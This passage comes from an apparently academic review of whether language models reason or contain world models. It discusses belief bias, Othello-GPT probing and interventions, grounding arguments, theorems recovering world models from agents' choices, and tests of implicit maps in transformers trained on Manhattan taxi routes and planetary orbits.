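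A failure on an altered problem can also have several causes. A model that subtracts the five small kiwis may be copying the solution to a similar problem, or it may have learned that exam questions seldom mention a number without a reason. A pupil could make the same mistake for the second reason. Success can mislead too, because published problems may end up in the next model's training data. The test is most informative when researchers write the alterations after training and keep them private.

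Entirely new problems are better evidence against lookup. Millière and Buckner note that language models have become increasingly good at advanced mathematics competition problems, which require valid proofs. If the organisers write the problems after a model's training ends, the model cannot have memorised the solutions. The problems may still resemble older ones, since competitions reuse methods, but the resemblance is in the method of proof. A system that recognises that a known method will solve an unfamiliar problem, and applies it correctly, is doing much of what mathematics students learn to do.

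The sceptic also has to name some success that would count against interpolation. If the sceptic takes a model's success on any problem as proof that the problem was similar to its training, no result could refute the charge. Gupta and Pruthi made the same complaint about people who defend world models by adding another abstraction after every failure.

### Association between words

Block also discusses a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitates a psychiatrist. It looks for key words and ranks them by priority. If you type "My father is afraid of everybody", it picks "father" over "everybody" and gives one of its stock replies about fathers, perhaps asking what else you associate with yours. It draws on the same replies for "Everybody is afraid of my father", because it doesn't take into account who is afraid of whom. The program still fooled people, and Weizenbaum's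 secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

Association doesn't depend on how words are related, which makes it fairly easy to test for. The tester keeps the words and changes the relation between them. A system that relies on association will give much the same answer to both versions, while a system that represents the relation should change its answer when the right answer changes. Studdiford and Lupyan used problems of this kind, in which the obvious association leads to the wrong answer. In one, a glass is on a table and Ali bumps into something else. The glass should stay whole, even though "glass" is associated with "breaks".

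They also checked whether simple word statistics could explain their results by measuring how common each problem's three-word sequences were and how predictable its text was to GPT-2. Larger models' answers still helped predict people's answers after the researchers controlled for both measures. So common word combinations don't fully explain the resemblance between models and people, although these measures could miss more complex associations.

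On most accounts, a step that depends on association alone is not an inference. For example, a depressed person who thinks of suffering whenever he notices he is having fun has not concluded anything. But an association can suggest an answer that someone then checks. Buckner also regards inference as a flexible kind of association, so he would say that some steps are both associations and inferences.

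### Logic problems and what they are about

The remaining criticism is that a system responds to all of a problem's content when only its form should matter. Psychologists have known for decades that people do this too, even with simple logic problems.

In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." The answer is the A and the 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Usually no more than about one person in ten gets this right, and many choose the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back.

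The task becomes much easier when the rule is that anyone who drinks beer must be old enough, and the cards show "beer", "cola", "22" and "16". Most people correctly choose "beer" and "16". The logical form of the choice is the same in both versions, so people who had mastered it should do equally well on both. Familiar content may not fully explain the difference, since the new rule is about what people are allowed to do, while the original describes the cards.

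Belief has a similar effect. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked people whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. Some conclusions were believable and others weren't, and people accepted them at these rates:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones, an effect called belief bias. But when the conclusion was unbelievable, they accepted valid arguments more than five times as often as invalid ones, so they were not simply reporting what they believed.

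Lampinen and colleagues (2024), whose work Millière and Buckner describe, found the same effects in language models. On syllogisms, Wason's task and judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, models did better when logic and ordinary belief agreed and worse when the two conflicted. The models were also less confident on the problems that took people longer.

Millière and Buckner suggest, following Shea's distinction, that content-specific associations can help or hinder a more general procedure that works alongside them. This fits the figures for belief bias. Studdiford and Lupyan cite Lupyan's earlier observation that people who can state the rule for even numbers still sometimes judge 798 to be odd, and that many who get it right say it is "less even" than 400. Associations that interfere with the rule would explain both results.

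### Everyday problems in people and models

A defender of human reasoning could say that people use sound world models in everyday life and stumble only over artificial puzzles like syllogisms. Studdiford and Lupyan tested this with 433 short problems about everyday situations, in 11 categories, and gave each of 142 people 55 of them. Each problem had a blank and two possible answers. Some were about predicting what would happen, and others were about inferring what had probably caused an outcome. The researchers gave the same problems to 46 language models, 42 of which had publicly available weights.

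People did well when an action had its usual effect, but less well when it had none. They also found directions easier when the problem mentioned a distant city than when it mentioned a nearby object, which should make no difference:

| Category | Example | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| An object's state changes | Ali pours water into an empty cup. Is it wet or dry? | 92% |
| An object's state does not change | An empty glass is on the table. Ali fills the sink. Is the glass wet or dry? | 79% |
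| Compass direction, distant place | Chicago is north of Ali. Ali turns around. Is it north or south of him? | 64% |
| Compass direction, nearby object | A box is east of Ali. Ali turns around. Is it east or west of him? | 58% |

The answers of gemma-4-12b, a fairly small model from Google, best matched people's. It got only 61% right, but it did poorly in the same categories as people. Across the 22 combinations of category and question type, its results correlated with people's at 0.89. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 resembled people less because they avoided many of the mistakes people make.

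Changing one noun could greatly change how many people answered correctly. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder. When the problem mentioned stew instead, fewer than 1% did. The researchers then tested a second group, whose size the paper gives as 70 in one place and 49 in another, and repeated the questions that its members had got wrong. People often gave the same wrong answer again and defended it in writing, so the errors were not just lapses of attention.

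Next, the researchers examined the models' attention heads, which the paper sometimes calls neurons. For each problem, they wrote three versions that changed the right answer, for example by replacing "north" with "south", and three that changed only irrelevant content, for example by replacing "painting" with "mountain". They measured how much each head's response to these changes affected the model's preference for the right answer. They classified heads that responded mainly to irrelevant changes as content-sensitive, and heads that responded mainly to changes to the right answer as abstraction-sensitive.

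Studdiford and Lupyan then disabled attention heads by setting their output to zero. Disabling content-sensitive heads quickly made gemma-4-12b's answers less like people's. Disabling abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the resemblance less than disabling random heads did. They found the same difference between the two kinds of head across 15 models. They conclude that everyday causal reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in people as well as in language models. They think this suits everyday problems, whose answers usually depend on particulars. They don't deny that people or models have abstract world models, and they point out that people can reflect and see their mistakes.

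Their evidence that people respond to irrelevant content is good, but the conclusion about mechanisms is less secure. The resemblance to people depends on which problems are easier or harder for a model. Disabling a head that pushed the model equally towards the right answer on every problem would leave the resemblance intact, even though that head could be doing useful abstract work. Disabling the content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' preference for right answers more than disabling the others did, which partly answers this worry, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker. The argument about people is also indirect, since similar mistakes can come from different mechanisms and the researchers intervened only on the models.

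In the stew problem, someone who hears that Ali turned on the stove may assume that he is about to heat the stew, since people normally mention things because they matter. They are less likely to assume this about coffee, which people seldom heat on a stove. These assumptions rely on knowledge of how kitchens work, which a good world model would contain. That knowledge leads to the wrong answer here because the problem places the stew on the table, but it would help in a real kitchen.

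A process can respond to content and still be inference. A rule-governed step can give different answers for coffee and stew if the thinker adds a premise about how people heat each one. But the charge of pattern matching is fair when content sways an answer that should depend on form alone, as in belief bias. Such a step is not purely formal, so a standard that accepts only formal steps must exclude it, in people as well as in machines.

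### Language models as Markov chains

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that language models are statistical pattern matchers and do not reason, however good their answers are. Because a language model has a finite vocabulary and can read only a limited length of text, it is mathematically a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its current state. The state here is the text the model can currently read. Højer calls the rule that gives the probabilities of the next token a kernel. Training adjusts the kernel to fit a body of text but does not require it to obey logic. On this view, when a model appears to reason, training has fitted its kernel to a regularity that happens to resemble a logical rule.

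Højer proposes two ways to measure how close the resemblance is. The first is to rewrite a problem without changing its logic and measure how much the model's probabilities change. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.97 in one version and 0.90 in the other, and "no" the rest, the change is 0.07. The second is to give the model premises and measure how far the probability of a conclusion that follows from them falls short of 1. This second measure only works if the question allows a single answer, because a model cannot give two different conclusions each a probability near 1 as the next thing it writes, even if both follow from the premises.

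These would be useful measurements, and Højer is right that training doesn't guarantee logical consistency. But if reasoning required such a guarantee, people wouldn't qualify either, because they are prone to belief bias. Højer suggests replacing "reasoning" with "inference" in the statistical sense, which is roughly what machine learning calls prediction. That would save researchers some confusion, but it wouldn't settle whether a model also draws conclusions.

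The larger difficulty is that a kernel describes only which outputs follow which inputs. Wu's network also has a kernel, since it turns the text of a program into probabilities for the answer, but it does this by tracing variables through the program. Block's machine gives the same replies as a thinking person by looking them up in a list. A description that leaves out how a system produces its replies is therefore not enough to determine whether it reasons.

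A full table of a language model's kernel would be even less feasible than Block's list. For texts of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, it would need 10^2000 rows, each with a probability for every word. No model can store that table, so a model must compute each row from something far smaller. It might use a general procedure, a collection of rough shortcuts or a mixture of the two, and its kernel would be a Markov kernel in every case.

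## Finding out whether a system contains a world model

To find out whether a language model uses a representation of the world or relies on shortcuts, researchers have to look at its activations. A sensible procedure has three steps, similar to those that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed for language models in 2023:

1. Show that the activations carry information about the domain.
2. Show that the system uses this information.
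3. Show that when the internal value is wrong, the system makes the errors that this wrong value would lead to.

The last step matters because a representation can be false. Smoke carries information about fire, but when it comes from a smoke machine, only a person who concludes that there is a fire is mistaken. An internal state represents a square on a board as black only if it can be wrong about that square.

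### Reading a board from activations

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small network trained on the game of Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. All the trapped discs then change colour. The network was given only a list of moves, without the board, and its task was to predict the next move. Each move was written as the name of a square, such as "D6".

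In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one version of their network on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship Othello games, and another on 20 million games in which a program had picked legal moves at random. On games it had not seen, the version trained on random games gave an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. They also trained the network after removing every game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, and it still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time. Memorised games cannot explain this, although different openings can lead to the same position.

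The researchers then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time. More flexible probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong only 1.7% of the time for the network trained on random games and 9.4% for the one trained on championship games.

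A flexible probe might compute the board state by itself, in which case its accuracy would reveal nothing about the network. To check this, Li and colleagues trained the same probes on an untrained network, whose activations still preserve some information about the moves. The flexible probes were wrong at least 25% of the time, hardly better than the linear ones. Their higher accuracy on the trained network therefore came from the network's training. Another common check is to train a probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those almost as well as the real ones, its success with the real ones is weak evidence about the network.

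Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why the linear probes failed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white, so a black disc counts as "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A linear probe cannot recover the colour from this, because no fixed weighted sum can pick out discs that are "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. When the researchers trained a linear probe to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, it was right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for the actual colours. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, since the researcher may have looked for it in the wrong terms.

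The finding holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and report that all of them learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

### Flipping a square

A probe can detect information that has no effect on what the network does. To test whether Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues took a game in progress, picked one square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer because the network would otherwise partly restore the original board from information they had not changed.

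They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. If there were eight such moves, for example, they took the network's eight most probable predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the adjustment and 2.68 without it. They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where the averages were 0.06 with the adjustment and 2.59 without it. The results on these boards are especially good evidence, because the network cannot have learned the right moves for them from examples.

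Nanda and colleagues got the same result with a simpler change. Their linear probe had identified a direction in the activations for each of "mine", "yours" and "empty", so they added some of the relevant direction at each layer. The average number of errors was 0.10 when they flipped a disc and 0.02 when they erased one, compared with about 2.7 when they changed nothing.

These experiments also partly address the third step. After the change, the network's internal board is wrong about the actual game, and the network predicts moves that are illegal in that game but would be legal if the internal board were right. However, the experimenters caused these errors. Showing that the network's own mistakes have the same source would be more convincing. The championship version would suit this test because about one in twenty of its top predictions is illegal. Researchers could collect positions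 where the probe's board differs from the true one, then check whether the network's illegal moves would be legal on the probe's board. If they usually were, the mistakes would come from a false representation. If not, something other than the board would be affecting the predictions. There is already some reason to suspect this, because Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the network often computes the legal moves before it has finished computing the board.

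### Conditions for a world model

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) turns this kind of experiment into a definition of a world model. A person can watch an Othello game and write down where the discs are, or give the list of moves to the network and read the board from its activations with a probe. If the two boards match, at least approximately, the network contains a model of the board. The definition requires the probe to be simple, because a sufficiently complicated one could calculate the board from any activations that preserve the moves. What the probe reads must also be a simple function of the world, which in practice often means one that people can understand.

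Three further conditions exclude trivial cases:

| Condition | Requirement | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | An equally simple probe cannot get the same information from the input | Met for colour, but not for whether a square is empty, since the list of moves names the squares that players have filled |
| Emergent | A simple probe cannot get it from the output either | Probably met, since the legal moves leave the colour of many discs open |
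| Causal | Changing the model changes some aspect of the output as expected | Met by the experiments that flipped squares |

The first condition is easy to overlook. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of places from the activations of language models. But Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of this kind. A map found in the activations may therefore have been in the text from the start.

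The third condition does not require the world model to determine everything the network does. In one example from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, a network learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and researchers found a single unit whose activation tracked whether the review was positive or negative. When they held that unit at one value, the network wrote positive text, and at another it wrote negative text. The unit controlled the tone without determining which character came next. A world model can also be local, meaning it works only for some inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

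Unlike other definitions, this definition does not require a network to simulate what would happen next, and it does not treat accurate behaviour as sufficient, because a lookup table could produce that behaviour. A network can meet its conditions by representing the current state of a domain.

### Why matching structure is not enough

A world model has to preserve the structure of its domain, but preserving structure isn't enough to make something a world model. We can find a match between almost any two things if they have enough parts and we are free to choose how to pair them. Suppose we pair ten books on a shelf, from left to right, with ten towns ordered from west to east. "Left of" on the shelf then matches "west of" on the ground for all 45 pairs of towns, but the books don't represent the towns. Versions of this worry go back at least to the mathematician Max Newman in 1928.

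Shea argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that the system must exploit the match. Its processing must respond to the relation among its internal states, and the match must help explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. The order of the books would meet both conditions if a traveller used it to decide which way to walk and arrived because the order was right. If someone then swapped two books, the traveller would sometimes go the wrong way.

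*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) illustrates the idea with cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. According to several models of how mammals plan routes, the brain can use these relationships between cells to find a short path before the animal moves. If that is right, the match between cells and places helps explain how the rat gets to its food. A biologist who had observed only the match could not yet conclude that the rat has a map.

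Othello-GPT passes this test for its own task, since its predictions are legal when its internal board is right and go wrong in predictable ways when someone alters that board. The evidence from ordinary language models is often less complete. Williams describes a study in which the activations for colour words partly matched how similar the colours look to people, so that "violet", for example, would be closer to "purple" than to "olive". The match was modest but unlikely to be due to chance. To conclude that the models represent colours, we would also need to know that they use this match to do something, and that the match with colours, rather than with something else, explains their success.

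### Systems trained only on text

That last requirement leads to a well-known objection. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages by underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the islanders. It may send sensible answers about coconuts, but Bender and Koller say it doesn't know what coconuts are, because it has never been able to connect the signals with the things they refer to. They think a language model trained only on text is in the same position.

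Williams explains that a structure inside a language model may match the world only because both match patterns in text. People often mention neighbouring towns together, so a model that tracks which names occur together will end up with something like a map. If the model only predicts text, the patterns in the text may fully explain its success, and the map-like structure's resemblance to real geography would add nothing to the explanation.

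In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière respond to the objection by arguing that an internal state can be about the world if it carries information about the world and training preserved it for that reason. Text can supply the information, since people write about real things. It is less clear how predicting text would select for truth, but developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers. A rater who approves of "Lyon is north of Marseille" may do so because of where the cities are, rather than because the sentence sounds familiar. States that help a model give such answers can then acquire the function of tracking the cities. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think adding pictures or a robot body is necessary for this, or enough by itself.

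Williams sees a difficulty with relying on information in this way, because people often write about things that are absent, long gone or imaginary. The word "coconut" is therefore a poor sign that there is a coconut near the writer. He still thinks text-only models may represent real things, if they exploit the right structural correspondences.

Together, these replies show that the objection does not rule out representations of the world in a text-only system, but we still need evidence that a particular model has them. Twinned towns would make a useful test, because texts often mention them together even though they may be far apart. If a model's internal map put them close together and its travel advice was wrong as a result, the map would reflect patterns in the text rather than geography. If the map put them in the right places, and altering it changed the advice accordingly, it would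 be much harder to say that the model represents only words. The answer may also depend on which feature of the world we think a system represents. For example, Othello-GPT's input contains good evidence about which player owns each disc, but none about what the discs are made of.

### The good regulator theorem

Researchers cannot probe a network that a company keeps private, and a probe finds only what someone thought to look for. It would therefore help to be able to prove from a system's behaviour that it contains a world model.

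People often cite a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby as if it showed whether a system contains a world model. Their paper is called *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator controls an outcome, as a thermostat controls the temperature of a room. Conant and Ashby measured how well it does so by the outcome's entropy, which is lower the more predictable the outcome is, and zero if the outcome never varies. They showed that under certain strong assumptions, the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy always responds to the same state of the system with the same action. They called this mapping from states to actions a model of the system.

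Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the mapping could assign the same action to every state. Suppose a well-insulated room stays at 20 degrees as long as the heater is on low, whatever the weather. The best regulator leaves the heater on low. This regulator fits the theorem's description of a model of the weather, but it does the same thing in a heatwave and a blizzard. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add that the theorem's assumptions are very unlikely to hold in real settings. The theorem therefore shows that a good regulator need not act at random, which is a much weaker result than its title claims.

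### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a more informative result, in response to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations. Their theorem concerns an agent that sees the whole state of a simple environment and never chooses at random. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. Richens and colleagues count an estimate of these probabilities, with limited error, as a world model.

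The agent must also be competent at a wide range of goals. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

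In the proof, we offer the agent bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. We give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It must first commit to one by pressing a red or a blue button, and then push the door ten times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times, and if it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times.

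| r | Chance of success after red | Chance of success after blue | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

A perfect robot switches from blue to red when r reaches 7. An observer who knows nothing about the door can infer from this that it opens on between 65% and 74% of pushes. With 100 pushes, the range would be about one percentage point wide. The observer learns less from a less competent robot. If δ is 0.5, the robot may press either button when r is 6 or 7, because even the worse choice has more than half the better one's chance of success. But it must press blue when r is 5 and red when r is 8. The observer can reconstruct the whole environment by repeating the procedure for every action and outcome.

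If p is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most:

```
√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

For the door, with δ at 0.1, the bound is about 0.22 at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have an error below 0.07 at depth 1,001. The bound is less demanding for rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the permitted error at depth 1,001, with δ at 0.1, would be about 0.0015, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent could meet the bound without having learned that the door ever opens.

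The result does not apply to agents that pursue only one-step goals. Suppose a robot only has to get through a door on its next action, and can either push or pull. It should push if pushing works 90% of the time and pulling 60%, and also if the figures are 3% and 2%. Its choice shows that pushing is better but puts no limit on how likely pushing is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that this holds in general for agents whose goals end with the next state. Longer goals reveal more because they let the observer compare repeated attempts at the same transition with a chosen number of successes.

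### How far the result reaches

No real agent is competent at every goal. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a small environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and found that at every depth the agents failed completely at some goals. The theorem's guarantee does not cover such agents, but the procedure still recovered the environment fairly accurately, and the average error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem would predict.

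Lu, Wu and colleagues (*World Models in Pieces*, 2026) prove that the problem is unavoidable for a large class of agents. If an agent's choices depend only on its goal and the current state, and it is not perfect, then for any δ between 0 and 1 there is some sufficiently deep goal at which it falls short. This makes uniform competence a poor assumption for very long tasks, but it doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, which fixes the depth in advance. Lu and colleagues instead test the agent on goals that depend on a single transition, and derive a bound for that transition alone. For example, an agent could have an accurate model of how a login page works and a poor model of the rest of the website. Their procedure compares the agent's choices with the true probability, so it suits environments that the tester already understands.

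The original theorem also assumed that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that chose between red and blue by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best chance of success, even though its choices would carry no information.

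In the proof of this extension, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random after its first choice, because it will eventually reach the door often enough and the goals set no time limit. The only "reasoning" (the quotation marks are Cifuentes's) is in the first step, where the agent has to make the choice with the better odds. It can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has done so. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if agents also had to be quick.

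### What recovery from choices shows about reasoning

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy, its mapping from situations and goals to actions, encodes a world model. They do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense, so the theorem is most useful to someone defending the possession reading. On the use reading, we would still need to know what procedures the agent uses to choose its actions.

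It is also doubtful whether the theorem establishes a world model in the sense that requires an internal representation. Since an agent's activations determine its choices, any information its choices reveal must be somewhere in the system. But an observer has to present a series of goals to recover one probability, and there may be no simple probe that can read that probability from the activations. A machine like Block's, which stores an action for every situation and goal, would meet the theorem's conditions if the stored actions were good enough, even though it would only look them up.

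Richens and colleagues think their method is safer than altering activations in one respect. They argue that requiring an agent to adapt properly when someone changes its internal map comes close to assuming that it has a causal world model, which is what researchers were trying to show. This criticism would be fair if researchers took the adaptation for granted, but the Othello researchers measured it and could have found that flipping a square made no difference to the predicted moves.

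The example of the ten towns shows why such experiments are still necessary. An observer could recover the order of the towns equally well from the table of all 45 answers or from the position system, by counting how often each town is given as the one further west. The observer could tell the two systems apart only by changing what they store.

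## Measuring how faithful the model is

A world model can be right in some places and wrong in others. For example, someone may know their own neighbourhood well but be confused about how it connects to the rest of the city. What a system can safely infer depends on how much of its model is correct, and a long record of correct answers can be a poor measure of that.

### Why correct next steps are not enough

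Vafa, Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) with a simplified version of Connect 4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns until every column is full. A system that picks a column at random and keeps track of nothing makes a legal move unless it picks a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, its move is legal in more than 99% of possible positions. The system would do almost perfectly on the usual test, which checks whether a system's preferred next move is legal, even though it has no information about the board.

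A system that gave exactly the right set of legal moves after every possible history would have recovered the rules completely. But one that is nearly always right about the next move can be very far from recovering them, because many different positions allow the same next moves.

A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s suggests a better test. It concerns finite automata, which have a limited number of states and a rule for which state each move leads to. Two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both (provided the automaton has no duplicate states). For example, MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports Keyon Vafa's comparison with a frog that jumps along a row of lily pads, calling out "left", "right" or "stay". Suppose there are five pads and the frog starts on pad 1, at the left-hand end:

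| Calls so far | Frog is on | One jump, either way | "Left, left" | "Right, right, right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Pad 2 | Legal | Illegal | Legal |
| Right, right, left | Pad 2 | Legal | Illegal | Legal |
| Right, right | Pad 3 | Legal | Legal | Illegal |

The next call alone can't distinguish pad 2 from pad 3, because the frog can jump either way from both. Telling them apart takes two jumps to the left or three to the right.

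Vafa and colleagues derive two measures from the theorem. To measure compression, they pick two histories that lead to the same state and check whether the system allows the same continuations after both. A system that allows "left, left" after "right, right, left" but not after "right" makes a compression error. The score is the share of cases without this error.

The distinction test takes pairs of histories that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal after one history but illegal after the other. Recall is the share of these differences that the system reproduces, and precision is the share of the system's differences that are real. A system that always permits every move scores perfectly on compression but zero on distinction recall, so neither measure is enough by itself.

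A language model gives every move some probability, so the researchers also need a cut-off. In their main results, they count a continuation as permitted if each move in it has a probability above 1%. This is harsh, because a system that gives a turn a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another counts as treating the two histories differently.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests a simpler property called soundness. A system is sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal history that can still continue. The paper looks for adversarial sequences, which are legal histories after which the system chooses an illegal move. One is enough to refute soundness. But a system can be sound without having a world model. On the lily pads, for example, a system that always chooses "stay" never makes an illegal move.

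### Directions for Manhattan taxis

Vafa and colleagues applied compression and distinction to routes through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, used a program to generate routes between such points, and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They then trained transformers to predict the next direction. One learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from 91 million random routes.

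The first model was very good at its task. For pairs of start and destination it had not seen, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. In all three models, a probe could usually read the taxi's current intersection from the activations, but the new measures gave a different picture:

| Trained on | Next turn legal | Intersection read correctly by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
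|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes, altered lengths | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random routes | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A model trained only on efficient routes may give a legal but wasteful turn less than a 1% probability because taxis rarely make such turns, not because it has the streets wrong. This may partly explain the first two models' low distinction recall. It is a weaker explanation for their compression scores, because the best way on from an intersection doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

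The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-route model's directions. They kept the intersections in their real places and used an algorithm that added false streets only when the directions would not fit the real ones. The map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that crossed over others like flyovers. Occasional slips could not explain this, because when the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the model's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

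The researchers then tested what happened when a taxi had to leave its planned route. At each turn, there was a 1% chance that they replaced the model's choice with a random legal direction. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes this as closing streets and adding detours, but the 1% was the chance of a replacement at each turn, not the share of streets closed, and the model was not told of any closure. The share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. It fell to 66% when the replacement was the legal direction to which the model gave the lowest probability.

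This drop suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail. The training routes averaged about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly 68% of such routes would have no detour, which is almost the same as the share that succeeded. The calculation is rough because routes vary in length.

The random-route model performed much better. It produced valid routes 99% of the time with a 1% chance of a detour, and 97% of the time with a 50% chance. It was robust in this test despite its compression errors and the impossible streets in its map, perhaps because the random routes covered so many unusual situations.

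Othello-GPT shows a similar contrast. The version trained on championship games did badly on both measures and failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves. The version trained on random games did well on both and kept playing almost perfectly. Experts avoid most of the positions the rules allow, so their games contain less information about the rules.

GPT-4 also did poorly on compression. Vafa and colleagues gave it puzzles about three people in three seats, and it solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. It scored 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a system can solve all the puzzles in a test without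 keeping a consistent record of the possibilities.

### Planets and the law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them:

```
F = G × m1 × m2 / r²
```

Kepler's laws predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law of gravitation also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

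Accurate predictions could come from either kind of knowledge, so the researchers looked at how the network learns something new. Suppose someone hears a few of the frog's histories and learns which ones ended with the frog catching a fly. If she thinks in terms of pads, she will expect a fly whenever another history ends on the same pad as one of those. The researchers call their version of this test an inductive bias probe. They give each state a label of 0 or 1 at random, train the network a little further on 100 labelled histories, and see how it labels others. They repeat this with many sets of labels. As in the compression and distinction tests, a network that has learned the states should treat histories that end in the same state alike, and usually tell different states apart.

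On a line of five positions, a transformer always predicted a legal move but scored only 0.48 on whether it treated histories with the same end point alike. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Networks did better with only two or three positions.

For the orbits, the relevant state consists of masses, relative positions and velocities. When the researchers gave the network examples of values calculated from this state, it generalised poorly. They also trained it further to predict force, but after seeing 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it still predicted the others poorly. They then trained it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's, and three left out distance. When the researchers ran the same search on predictions from a simple method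 that had access to the true state, it found the correct law every time.

A planet's mass, on which the force depends, is almost impossible to infer from its path, because light and heavy planets orbit a star in nearly the same way. The researchers allowed for this by rescaling each planet's forces in the solar-system test to remove the effect of its mass, and by supplying two true force values for each orbit in the larger test. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and it did no better. The strange formulas need not be laws that the network itself uses, because a search that can use sines and cosines will return something odd if no simple law fits the predictions.

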